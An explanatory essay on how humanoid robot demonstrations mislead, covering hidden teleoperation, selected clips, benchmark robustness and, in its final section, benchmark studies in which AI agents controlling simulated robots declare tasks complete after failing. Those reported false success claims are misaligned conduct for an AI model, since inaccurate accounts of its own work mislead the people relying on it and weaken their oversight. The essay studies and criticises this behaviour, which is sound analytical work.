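They could be right. If an operator took off the headset while the system was still tracking their hands, the robot would copy the gesture, and the sudden movement of both arms could upset its balance. Tesla had also used remote operators before. But it had trained Optimus on recordings of workers wearing headsets and motion-capture suits, and a policy might conceivably reproduce a gesture from those recordings. The robot could also have thrown up its arms because it was already falling, and the video does not show which explanation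 is correct.

Tesla did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment. Two months earlier, Musk had described a video of Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated", and said that nobody was controlling the Optimus that did kung fu at the premiere of *Tron: Ares*. Neither statement is about Miami, and even if both are true, a robot that can perform a learned kung fu routine may not be able to handle a table of loose bottles and a crowd.

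Some later articles made it sound more certain that Optimus had a remote operator. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* says the robot collapsed after its operator "apparently disconnected", and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says Optimus "was seemingly busted for teleoperation". A reader could easily miss the adverbs and conclude that someone had confirmed the teleoperation. Tesla could reduce the doubt by publishing the robot's control records, which should show whether a headset was connected when the robot fell.

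### People outside the frame

Other developers besides Tesla have kept operators out of sight. Just Tech describes a speaker at a technology conference who asked his humanoid for a hug. The audience applauded when it embraced him, but couldn't see the person controlling its every movement with a headset and remote. At a robot race, the camera operator filmed one team's humanoid but not the four engineers who accompanied it around the obstacle course. Two held a frame to catch it if it fell, and the other two steered it with a keyboard and a remote.

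The essay concludes that the autonomy described in headlines is a performance, not a real feature. That goes too far, because it treats all the human work behind a robot as the same. The laboratory's engineers spent months guiding a humanoid's movements and rearranging the space around it before it managed to take the cap off a bottle. They deserve credit, but every machine depends on the people who built it. Someone deciding whether to rely on a robot needs to know whether it would have done the same thing without anyone helping it at the time. The hug clearly fails that test, though the bottle opening might pass it for that one attempt.

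The essay is one person's account of one laboratory and the events around it, so it doesn't show how common hidden operators are. It does suggest why concealment may not feel like deception to those involved. The engineers saw their work as tinkering not worth mentioning to outsiders, so they may not have noticed what the audience was missing.

### NEO and its Expert Mode

1X is more open about its operators. It put NEO on sale on 28 October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month, and the Wall Street Journal published Joanna Stern's test of the robot at about the same time. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes a passage in which NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. It also needed more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores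 for you*, confirms that NEO did none of the tasks in the test autonomously. The Journal disclosed this to its viewers. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes an operator in the Journal's video explaining, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building."

The YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X's own launch film, which Gizmodo says had nearly 30 million views on X, labelled two scenes as autonomous, in which NEO got the door and put away the dishes. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, replied that every action the film presented as AI was 100% autonomous. 1X's product page also puts the word "Autonomous" beside clips of NEO walking to a person and putting away dishes. If the labels are accurate, the company told the truth about those scenes. But viewers had to notice which scenes had no label and work out that a person might be controlling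 NEO in the others.

The company's descriptions of laundry are confusing too. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement, lists folding laundry among the jobs NEO will do at the click of a button. But 1X's order page gives "Laundry" as its example of a job for Expert Mode, the company's name for remote help from its staff. The abilities the announcement promises from the first day are more modest: opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights.

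To use Expert Mode, an owner schedules a session and then lets the operator in with a spoken command or through a phone. According to SMARTmania, an employee in a headset directly controls the robot's movements, and BGR also writes that an employee takes over remotely. 1X writes that the Expert will "guide" or "remotely supervise" the robot, which could suggest someone watching the robot act autonomously. While the operator is connected, the light rings where NEO's ears would be change colour, to blue according to BGR. The owner can mark rooms as off limits, and 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view.

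SMARTmania reports that 1X started production at a factory in Hayward, California, at the end of April 2026, with an initial capacity of up to 10,000 robots a year. 1X employees had priority for the first robots. Some American customers are due to receive theirs before the end of 2026, and buyers in other countries must wait until at least 2027. 1X says customers reserved the whole first year's production in five days, though a reservation costs only a refundable $200.

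Early owners can expect a robot that does only basic tasks alone, and 1X has initially blocked it from cooking. BGR suggests that it probably can't handle tasks longer than 30 seconds. Børnich told Brownlee that he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026, but The Jerusalem Post reports that he admitted remote operators would do most of the work at first.

In January 2026, 1X introduced a model intended to help with tasks that had previously needed an Expert. It generates a short video of how the task should look and converts the video into movements. SMARTmania reports that the robot has trouble with pouring and drawing, and needs 12 seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement. At that rate, planning a two-minute shirt fold would take nearly five minutes.

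### When the operator is gone

Suppose an owner books an Expert to clear up after dinner every evening for a week. The Expert sets the wine glasses well back on the shelf, puts a cracked one aside and waits while the cat crosses the kitchen. To the owner, the robot looks careful. The next week she lets the robot work alone, without the person who spotted the crack. Her trust may have been accurate for the robot and the operator together and still be far too high for the robot alone.

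Occasional takeovers can mislead the owner even more. If the policy puts away 80 of every 100 glasses safely and an operator saves 19 of the other 20, only one ends up badly placed. Without the operator, 20 would. In general, if operators prevent a fraction r of the policy's failures, there will be 1/(1 − r) times as many failures without them. Better operators therefore hide more of the policy's weakness from the owner, and results worsen more sharply when no operator is available.

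A dropped connection can also cut off the operator in the middle of a task. The robot may stay standing, because its balance program runs on board, but no one is deciding where the glass in its hand should go. It could hold still, put the glass down or let the policy take over. If the policy takes over without any signal, a person in the room may not know that the operator is gone.

This account of how people come to rely on an absent operator is an inference rather than an experimental result. It is consistent with the cat-feeding study, in which people gave weight to their own experience. An owner who booked the session herself has good reason to discount what she saw, but her partner, who came home to a pile of folded shirts, may have no such reason.

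Hidden help from operators also makes it harder to work out who is responsible for an accident. Just Tech argues that people look for responsibility in the wrong place when they treat such a machine as independent. If a robot breaks a glass, people need to know whether the operator or the policy was in control before they can tell whether retraining the operator or replacing the policy might help.

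### A safeguard and a source of data

Makers defend the use of remote operators by saying they prevent accidents and help the robot learn. Token Runner cites an interview in which the chief executive of Zeroth, another robot company, said teleoperation in the home would be necessary for safety. The argument about learning is that each session records what the cameras saw and what a competent person did next, which a policy can learn to imitate. Børnich says 1X can't improve NEO without data from its customers' homes.

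Daring Fireball calls NEO a scam and doubts that 1X will ever make it autonomous enough to be practical. "Scam" doesn't seem to fit, since 1X showed a journalist its operator and sells the operator's help as a feature. The doubt about autonomy is more reasonable. Recordings of people doing chores are useful for training, as Embodied AI's method also assumes, but a buyer can't tell from that whether NEO will need a hundred hours of laundry recordings or a hundred thousand before it can fold a shirt alone.

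Expert Mode has a large gap as a safeguard because the Expert comes by appointment. An Expert who connects on Saturday to do the laundry can't step in when the robot misplaces a glass on Tuesday. An operator on standby could, but only if the robot or a monitoring program detected the problem and sent an alert.

Standby help is also expensive. If 10,000 robots each needed one hour of an operator's time a day, 1X would need 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and it plans to increase production tenfold by the end of 2027. The cost gives the company a strong reason to improve its robots' control policy, but also a reason to withdraw the operators before the policy is good enough. If the company reported only that its robots needed less help, customers would have trouble telling which had happened.

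### What disclosure would be enough

At a live event, the company should tell the audience about remote help before the robot appears, because a truthful answer to one guest who asks doesn't reach everyone else. In a video, every scene needs a label, including those where an operator or a programmed sequence controlled the robot. 1X labels only the autonomous scenes, which is better than no labels but leaves viewers to guess how the robot was controlled in the others.

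NEO's operator light mainly addresses privacy, which is also the main worry in much of the coverage of Expert Mode. People in the room who know what the light means can tell that someone may be looking at them. But 1X uses the same rings to show things such as battery status, so a visitor might well misread them. The light also does little for an owner who comes home after the session has ended. She needs a record of which chores the robot did alone, which an operator did, and when someone had to take over.

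Companies should also publish how often their robots need help. In an evaluation that Token Runner quotes, Figure tested its robots in 30 homes they had never seen and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. Figure reported a 56% success rate after first training the model on videos of people, compared with 9% without that training. Figure made these measurements itself, and the rule as quoted covers only safety interventions, so companies would need to count other kinds of help too. Even so, a 56% success rate gives a buyer a much better idea of what to expect than a video of a robot clearing a table perfectly.

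Better labels may not change behaviour much if Malle and colleagues are right that many reactions to robots are automatic. A more direct precaution would be for the owner to watch the robot do each new chore several times with the operator disconnected before letting it do that chore unsupervised.

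## What a successful demonstration shows

If an owner disconnects the remote operator and her robot puts a wine glass safely on the shelf, she has seen one successful performance, with that glass, in that kitchen. To be competent, the robot must do the task reliably and also manage similar ones, such as placing a taller glass, using a fuller shelf or working with the lights turned down.

One performance is often good evidence of a person's competence. Someone who pours wine neatly from one bottle can almost certainly pour it from another. A robot's policy may have learned to pour only from the bottle in its training recordings, so one successful pour is much weaker evidence that the robot can pour from other bottles.

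### Why a dancing humanoid misleads more than a dancing arm

In June 2026, Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* quoted Jonathan Hurst, a robotics researcher who cofounded the humanoid maker Agility Robotics. He said that people who see a robot arm dance may just find it cool, but people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do everything a human dancer can. He added that many start-ups exploit this assumption to raise money.

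This fits the habit that Malle and colleagues describe, because someone who sees a humanoid dance can assume it has a human dancer's other skills, but a robot arm has no human equivalent. Hurst was giving an expert opinion, though, and cited no experiment. Kopecka and Such found that appearance had only a small effect, which suggests that the gap between arm and humanoid could be smaller than he thinks. But they used still pictures, and a machine that moves like a person may be more persuasive.

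People also misjudge which feats are hard for robots. Sergey Levine, cofounder of the robot AI company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any environment is much harder than doing a backflip in one stage demo. Engineers know the weight and length of every part of the robot and can choose a flat floor, so each backflip is nearly the same problem, while pouring changes with every new combination of bottle, glass and table. The backflip looks harder because few people can do one.

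### What a genuine clip can leave out

Even if the robot in a video is acting alone, the company chooses which take to publish. A robot that succeeds one time in five needs five takes on average to produce a clean clip, and ten takes give it an 89% chance of at least one. A robot that never fails would produce the same clip, so the viewer learns only that the success rate is above zero.

The company may also speed up the video. Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, told Ars Technica that robots are usually very slow, and that companies sometimes disclose that a clip runs at two or four times normal speed. At four times normal speed, the two minutes NEO took to fold a shirt would last 30 seconds on screen. The higher speed also makes hesitation harder to see.

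A third possibility is that the scene was prepared. Before filming, an engineer can clear the shelf and put the glass exactly where it stood in the training recordings, and viewers won't be able to tell from the clip. Patel advises viewers to ask whether the robot is working in a new environment or in the one where it learned the task.

The movement itself may be rehearsed. In March 2026, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence presented OmniXtreme, software that lets a humanoid perform dozens of movements, such as backflips and martial arts kicks. The Beijing Municipal Government (2026) explains that the researchers first trained specialised "expert policies" for different movements. The feats were therefore chosen in advance, even though one program performs them all.

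A robot can also make its own decisions within a rehearsed repertoire. Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026) reports that two humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree can fight fully autonomously, using a dozen to about 20 actions. The robots can choose when to kick, but that ability doesn't help them with anything outside the repertoire.

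Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* reports that a humanoid performing a rehearsed dance to "Billie Jean" at a show in Shenzhen in May 2026 stumbled over a step, regained its balance, carried on and then fell in the same spot. A human dancer would probably have avoided the step the second time. The robot's balance control evidently worked once, but the routine may not have accounted for the step.

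A long livestream removes some of these doubts, because the company cannot pick the best take or speed up the footage. Ars Technica's *The Internet can't stop watching Figure AI's humanoid robots handling packages* (2026) reports that Figure streamed its humanoids placing thousands of packages on a conveyor belt for nearly a week. The stream showed only one task, so it was better evidence of endurance than of general skill.

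### How many successes are enough

Suppose the robot puts away ten glasses out of ten. A robot with a true success rate of 74% would do this about one time in 20, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Ten successes in ten trials therefore support a success rate of at least 74%, with 95% one-sided confidence. More generally, n successes without a failure support a rate of at least

0.05^(1/n)

| Successes in a row | Success rate they support |
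|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If a robot handles ten glasses an evening, its owner would have to check every glass for a month, and find no mistakes, to show that it is 99% reliable. A robot that reliable would still place a glass badly about once every ten evenings.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that conditions stay the same and that every attempt is counted. If a company films sets of ten until it gets a perfect one, a robot with an 80% success rate will produce one in about nine sets on average. The published set would look like evidence of a success rate of 74% or better, but a much worse robot could also have produced it if the company filmed enough sets.

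Most chores have several steps. If a chore has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each 95% of the time, it completes the whole chore only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). To complete it 95% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. A clip of one step, such as picking up a glass, can therefore make a robot seem much closer to clearing a table than it is.

Retrying makes a large difference. If the robot could detect each failed step and try it once more with the same chance of success, it would complete the chore about 97.5% of the time. But the robot has to notice the failure, and the step has to be repeatable, which it isn't if a glass has broken.

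### High scores in familiar scenes

A benchmark runs a policy through a fixed set of tasks and counts the successes, so no one can publish only the best attempt. LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, simulates a robot arm handling objects such as bowls and soup cans. Many policies now succeed more than 95% of the time, but the test scenes are very similar to the ones they trained on.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on the same tasks after changing one aspect of the scene, the robot or the instruction. Every policy did worse after every type of change. The table shows the drop in success rate in percentage points.

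| What changed | Average drop | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position, angle or field of view | 62 | 19 and 91 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 45 and 88 |
| Blur and other image noise | 40 | 10 and 70 |
| Extra objects, or the target object moved | 30 | 15 and 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 and 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 and 50 |
| Background textures | 23 | 3 and 65 |

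The success rate of π0, a policy from Physical Intelligence, fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Fei and colleagues call such changes modest, which is fair for some, but others are large. The camera could move up to twice as far away or swing up to 75 degrees around the scene, though a person would still find the right object.

When the researchers added unfamiliar objects to the scene, several policies did almost as well as before, so those policies could ignore clutter. But success fell sharply when the researchers moved the target object, which suggests that many policies had memorised where things were.

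The policies also seemed to cope fairly well with reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues tested whether they were using the instructions at all. With a blank instruction, the policy OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four task sets. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. In a familiar scene, a policy can pick the right action from the picture alone, so a viewer may wrongly conclude that it understood the request.

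The policies that Fei and colleagues tested apparently used vision, but in a way that depended heavily on the scenes they knew. When the researchers replaced all the camera images with black ones, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the camera overlooking the scene and left the one on the wrist, three policies still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. Fei and colleagues conclude that some policies repeat a memorised movement without using what they see, but these results make that doubtful as a complete explanation.

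Several changes at once can reduce a robot's success rate more than tests of each change alone would suggest. If a policy keeps 60% of its usual successes when the camera moves and 40% when the starting pose changes, it would keep 24% when both change, assuming the effects are independent. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did worse than this kind of calculation predicts. This matters in a home, where the light, the clutter and the robot's position all change from one evening to the next.

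### How 2026 policies do

Newer policies are considerably more robust, but most still lose a noticeable share of their successes. *ΔWAM* (2026) compares many policies on LIBERO-Plus, and *RoboSeed* (2026) gives detailed results for one more policy. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus overall | Camera changed | Starting pose changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
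| π0.5 (2025) | 96.9 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| Cosmos Policy (2026) | 98.5 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 63.3 |
| Policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) | 96.8 | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 |
| Fast-WAM (2026) | 97.6 | 51.5 | 16.4 | 44.5 |

These four policies score within two points of one another on standard LIBERO but differ by up to 34 points on LIBERO-Plus, so the standard score is a poor guide to which would cope best with a new scene. Other results from October 2026 fall within the same range. *ObjDream* (2026) reports 98.6% on LIBERO and 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus, and *X-World* (2026) reports 98.5% and 76.5%.

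*ΔWAM* claims the highest overall score, 87.8%, for its own policy. But weighting the policy's score for each type of change by the number of tasks of that type, as listed in *DIVA* (2026), gives only about 83%. The same calculation gives almost exactly the published totals for π0.5 and Cosmos Policy. *ΔWAM* may have weighted the tasks differently, but until that is clear, π0.5 is a safer choice for the best result in the comparison.

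An overall score can also hide a severe weakness. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), rewording the instructions did not hurt a new policy's performance, because a separate planner interpreted them first. But the policy's success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

Developers can fix some of these weaknesses by training for them. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings from varied scenes, and its success rate with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With a changed starting pose, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a method aimed at camera changes failed on only 101 of 1,599 camera tasks. These results depend on developers knowing what will change, and homes will also change in ways nobody thought to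 include in the training.

How well these results apply to humanoids is uncertain, because LIBERO simulates a single arm. A humanoid's cameras move with its head, so its training already includes many viewpoints, and it may cope better with a changed camera than these policies do. The starting pose could be a bigger problem, since a robot that walks to a table rarely stops in exactly the same position twice. Tests with two arms also show large drops. *ΔWAM* reports that π0.5 fell from 78.4% to 58.6% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which makes the same seven types of change.

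Developers can also test more directly whether a policy has memorised its training scenes. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes LIBERO-Pro, which tests a policy on an unseen task in a training scene and on objects that have swapped positions. A policy that always reaches for the same place should fail both tests.

### Unitree's H2-X

On 21 October 2026, Unitree released a video of a new humanoid, the H2-X. The robot dented a car door with a kick, lifted the front of a car, flipped after jumping from a platform about four metres high, and shielded a person from an attacker. Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’* (2026) reports that Unitree presented the robot as useful for security and rescue, and that some viewers looked forward to having a humanoid guard the house.

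Those viewers made the leap that Hurst describes. A guard has to tell a burglar from a neighbour who has come to feed the cat, and kicking a car door doesn't show that a robot can do this. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 유니트리 H2-X 공개…'경호·차량 들어올리기' 시연, 최대 8시간 작동*, points out that the video doesn't establish whether the robot was following a programmed sequence, being controlled remotely or acting autonomously. According to HK01's *宇樹科技機械人大型奔現翻車！宣傳片踢凹車門 現場騰空自爆飛腳*, the video ends with a small-print instruction for users to stay at least two to three metres from the robot, a distance that would be difficult to keep for anyone it was shielding.

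The next day, an H2-X attempted a side flip at a conference in Hangzhou, fell and lost the lower part of its right leg. World Journal's *更能打？宇樹機器人發布次日斷腿 網嘲「守護不了自己」* reports that the robot lost its balance and that the leg came off at the joint when it hit the padded floor. According to HK01, the leg broke first and made the robot fall. The control software may have been at fault if the robot lost its balance first, or the leg may have been too weak if it broke first. Unitree had not commented by 25 October, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026), so the cause is unknown.

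One failure is as weak a basis for judging a robot as one success. At 95% one-sided confidence, a single success is compatible with any true success rate above 5%, and a single failure with any rate below 95%. Some people online mocked the H2-X for failing a side flip, but it might land nine out of ten or one out of ten.

Selection also shapes which failures people see, because spectators are more likely to share a video of a robot losing its leg than one of an ordinary landing. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says the company has produced roughly 10,000 to 20,000 of its smaller G1 humanoids. If 10,000 robots each attempted one flip with 99.9% reliability, spectators could still film about ten falls.

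The fall is evidence against a claim that the H2-X lands side flips almost perfectly, since a robot that fails once in 300 attempts would be unlikely to fail on that particular one. It is very weak evidence about whether the robot could patrol a building. Wang himself treats general competence as still to come. In August he expected the industry's breakthrough to take two to ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At the conference where the robot fell, he said a breakthrough in robots' ability to understand and carry out real-world tasks could come as early as 2027.

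### What a demonstration should state

Levine's answer to the problem is large-scale evaluation in real environments, with numbers. A promotional clip can't replace that, but its caption could give viewers most of what they need to judge it:

- Trials: how many attempts the company made, including the ones it did not film, and whether it fixed the number beforehand.
- Failures: how many attempts failed, what went wrong, and what counted as a success. A glass standing partly over the edge of a shelf should not.
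- Interventions: each time a person steered, caught, reset or repaired the robot.
- Speed: the playback speed and the real duration, including pauses that the editor cut.
- Changes from training: which rooms, objects, lighting and instructions were new to the robot, and which it had practised with.

Researchers already do some of this. *RoboSeed* reports both successes and attempts, such as 1,050 out of 1,599 for camera changes. It also discloses that three tasks had conflicting success labels, which could put the overall score anywhere from 80.01% to 80.04%. The video for *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* shows two uncut trials of each real-robot task, one in the normal setup and one in a shifted setup, filmed so that viewers can see the shift.

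Even careful studies can run too few trials. *ΔWAM* tested real robots under several conditions, but only three times for each combination of task and condition. In the standard setup, its policy succeeded in all three attempts at inserting test tubes, but that result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%.

A useful caption for a home robot demonstration might read: "The robot placed 46 of 50 glasses safely, at normal speed and without help, in two kitchens that were new to it. It placed the other four too close to the edge." If the trials were independent, this result would support a success rate of at least 83% in kitchens like those two.

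## Robots that report success after failing

In a test, someone inspects every glass and counts the ones that stand safely, but an owner at home in the next room usually has only the robot's message that it has finished. How far she can rely on that message depends partly on what triggers it.

### How a robot decides that it has finished

The simplest way to program a robot to end a task is to have it stop after a fixed movement or a set time. An arm programmed to carry a glass to a shelf this way reaches its last position whether or not the glass is still in its hand. If the robot reports that it has finished whenever the movement ends, it sends the same message after dropping the glass as after placing it.

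A policy can also learn when to stop. Developers can add a stop signal to its outputs and train the policy on recordings of people doing the task, with the signal turned on at the end of each recording. If nearly all the recordings show successes, the policy may learn only what the end of the task usually looks like, such as an open hand moving away from a shelf. It might then stop after a failure that looks like a normal ending, or keep going after a success that looks unusual.

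In a third design, a language model makes the decision. The model receives camera images, selects an action such as grasping a cup, then repeats the process with images of the result. A model that works in a loop like this is called an agent. It finishes by issuing a command with a name like "done", often with a short written report.

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, gave an agent control of a simulated robot with wheels and one arm. Its jobs were to put a mug, a box and a cube in a cupboard, and to swap two objects. The agent ended each job by reporting success or failure, which the researchers could compare with the actual state of the room. They list hallucinated success among the system's significant limitations.

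An agent's commands can also mislead it. The simulated robot had no working fingers, so its grab command attached an object and reported success once the arm came close enough. On a real robot, the same rule would report a successful grasp even if the fingers had missed. The agent also saved its reports in a memory it could search before later jobs, so after a false report it might copy a method that had never worked.

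### What the robot did and what it reported

A false success report is a statement that a task is done when it is not. A missed success occurs when the robot completes the task but reports failure or carries on without reporting anything. A robot gives up correctly when it stops after failing and reports the failure. This is much better for the owner than a false success report, because she knows the task still needs attention. A robot can also fail and run out of time without reporting anything.

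*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted all of these outcomes. It gave agents three attempts at each of 25 tasks, such as stacking bowls or hanging up a mug, on a simulated two-armed robot. The agents wrote short programs to move the arms. Their instructions were to issue the "done" command when they had completed the task or could not continue, and to state whether they had succeeded. A hidden program then checked the result. The table shows the 75 attempts by each of the three best combinations of model and software. Codex and Claude Code are coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make the two models.

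| Result and report | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own software | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, reported success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Succeeded, reported failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Succeeded, no report | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Failed, reported success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failed, reported failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed, no report | 3 | 11 | 18 |

GPT-6 Astra correctly reported 70% of its failures, compared with 37% and 29% for the two Claude combinations. It failed only 20 times, so its true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Across all nine combinations in the study, agents reported failure after only 2 of 184 successes and gave no report after another 9.

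Missed successes were much more common in VIGIL, a test that Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Done, But Not Sure*. The test has 1,000 short tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object, turning on a lamp or reporting whether a door is open. The agent sees only through a camera at its own position, and nothing tells it whether an action worked. VIGIL gives one score for getting the world into the right state and another for doing that and reporting it correctly.

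Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the right state in nearly the same share of tasks, 40.4% and 39.9%, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported correctly in 37.1% of tasks and InternVL3.5-38B in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 tasks where InternVL3.5-38B had reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without reporting, mostly by moving around. A home robot with this problem might place a glass safely on a shelf and then take it off again.

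Other models reported too readily. GPT-5.4 ended 54% of all its VIGIL tasks with a false report, and Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did so in 70%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are better evidence of the kinds of mistake agents make than of how well the best current agents perform.

### The same model with very different rates

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found high rates of false reports with newer models. Its 30 tasks for simulated robot arms included standing up dominoes so that they topple in a chain, finding a hidden egg and folding a T-shirt. Each run ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up or reached a limit. Reaching the goal did not end the run, so the agent had to judge when to stop.

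Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, declared 82.1% of its failed runs complete, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, declared 70.9% of its failed runs complete. The published percentages are consistent with 96 of 117 failures for Claude Code and 78 of 110 for Codex. They also imply that both agents declared all their successful runs complete, though this is partly because they declared almost all runs complete.

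*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two models in the same coding tools and found lower rates. The agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot through an on-screen panel with "Done" and "Give up" buttons. The tasks followed unusual rules, such as loading coloured blocks into a box in a particular order. The table shows the percentage of failed runs that ended with each button. The few others reached the step limit.

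| Model | Declared the task done | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | 44 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 56 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 45 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 | 55 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 76 |

GPT-6 Astra in Codex reported 71% of its failures as successes in RUIBench, 24% in ICLWorld and 15% in CodeActionBench, so a single figure for how honestly a model reports its failures would be misleading.

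The tasks are one likely reason, because some failures are easier to mistake for success than others. In one ICLWorld run, GPT-6 Astra lowered a block into a box, saw that it had not settled, tried repeatedly to grasp it again and then gave up. That failure is obvious, but when an agent stands up four dominoes and knocks one over, the result looks almost right. None of the studies measured how close the failures came to success, so this remains a guess.

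The rules for stopping also differ. CodeActionBench makes the agent state whether it succeeded when it stops, which may prompt it to consider whether it did. RUIBench and ICLWorld both have separate commands for completing a task and giving up, but ICLWorld's rates are much lower, so the choice of commands can't be the whole explanation.

An agent that runs out of time may never say whether it thinks it succeeded. In CodeActionBench, 345 of the 491 failed attempts ended without any claim, nearly always because the agent had reached a limit. Claude Opus 5 made false reports in 27% of its failures in Claude Code and 34% in the benchmark's own software, but this was because it ran out of time more often in Claude Code. Among the failures in which it made a claim, the rates were almost identical, at 11 of 23 in Claude Code and 13 of 27 in the benchmark's software.

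The share of failures reported as successes can also rise while the number of false reports falls. Bai and colleagues compared Claude Code choosing one action at a time with Claude Code writing programs of several actions. With programs, it declared 86% of its failures complete, up from 71%, but it failed less often, so the number of false reports in 90 runs fell from 27 to 19.

### What a "done" message is worth

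Most of these studies report the share of failed tasks that an agent reports as complete. An owner who has just been told that a job is finished needs to know instead what share of "done" messages are false.

Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks, succeeds at 60 and reports all 60 as done. It also reports 33 of its 40 failures as done, a rate close to Claude Code's in RUIBench.

| | Reported as done | Reported as not done | Total |
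|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Failed | 33 | 7 | 40 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The owner receives 93 "done" messages, and 33 of them are false. A "done" message therefore raises the chance of success she can expect only slightly, from 60% to about 65%. The seven reports of failure are all true, so she should act on them.

If the robot reports all its successes as done, the share of false messages is

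f(1 − s) / (s + f(1 − s))

where s is its success rate and f is the share of failures that it reports as done. With f at 82.5%, as in the illustration, only 8% of "done" messages are false if the robot succeeds 90% of the time, but 66% are false if it succeeds 30% of the time. A more skilful robot therefore sends more accurate messages even if it is no better at judging its own work. If the same robot moves to a harder kitchen, its messages become less accurate, and the owner gets no warning of this from the messages themselves.

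In RUIBench, Claude Code succeeded 70% of the time overall and 74% of the time when it claimed to have completed the task. For Codex, the figures were 72% and 78%. In CodeActionBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 73% of the time overall and 95% of the time when it claimed success. Reports as accurate as Astra's would be useful in a home.

In ICLWorld, GPT-6 Astra reported only 24% of its failures as done, but it succeeded in only about 26% of robot runs. If it reported all its successes as done, the same formula shows that roughly 40% of its "done" messages were false, nearly twice the 22% in RUIBench.

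### Why agents report success after failing

An agent may be unable to see that it has failed. In RUIBench's T-shirt folding task, a 2 cm error covers only about eight pixels in the head camera's image. It could be just as hard to see that part of a wine glass's base is over the edge of a shelf. Models also make mistakes on easier tasks. In one group of VIGIL tasks, the agent only had to look at an object and report its state, such as on or off. GPT-5.4 finished with a correct report 72% of the time.

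However, poor vision does not explain most of Codex's false reports. Bai and colleagues took the last images the agents received before declaring the task complete and showed them to a copy of GPT-6 Astra that had not controlled the robot. This judge recognised 81% of Codex's false claims as failures and accepted 99% of its true ones. Codex was running the same model, so the model could usually recognise a failure when it only had to assess the result. The judge also recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims, but that could be because GPT-6 Astra reads images better than Claude Opus 5.5.

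These figures cover 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers left out six tasks whose final images did not clearly show the outcome, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent had completed. The judge would probably miss more failures across a full range of chores. Shaji and colleagues' results suggest that vision is only part of the problem, because their agent received information about the room as text and still hallucinated success.

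Agents may instead use "done" as a default way to stop. In VIGIL, between 65% and 88% of each main model's false success reports came when the agent had neither moved closer to the object nor changed anything relevant to the task. Chen and colleagues note that their test cannot distinguish an agent that misjudged the situation from one that ended the task regardless of the evidence.

A third possibility is that agents check whether they carried out their actions but not whether those actions achieved the goal. In one RUIBench run, Codex declared the domino task complete even though it noted in its written report that one domino had fallen. It did not conclude that the chain was broken. Someone using a phone app that showed only "task complete" would not have learned about the fallen domino. On a real robot arm, a program that Claude Code wrote placed three dominoes without checking the gaps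 between them, and the agent wrongly declared the task complete.

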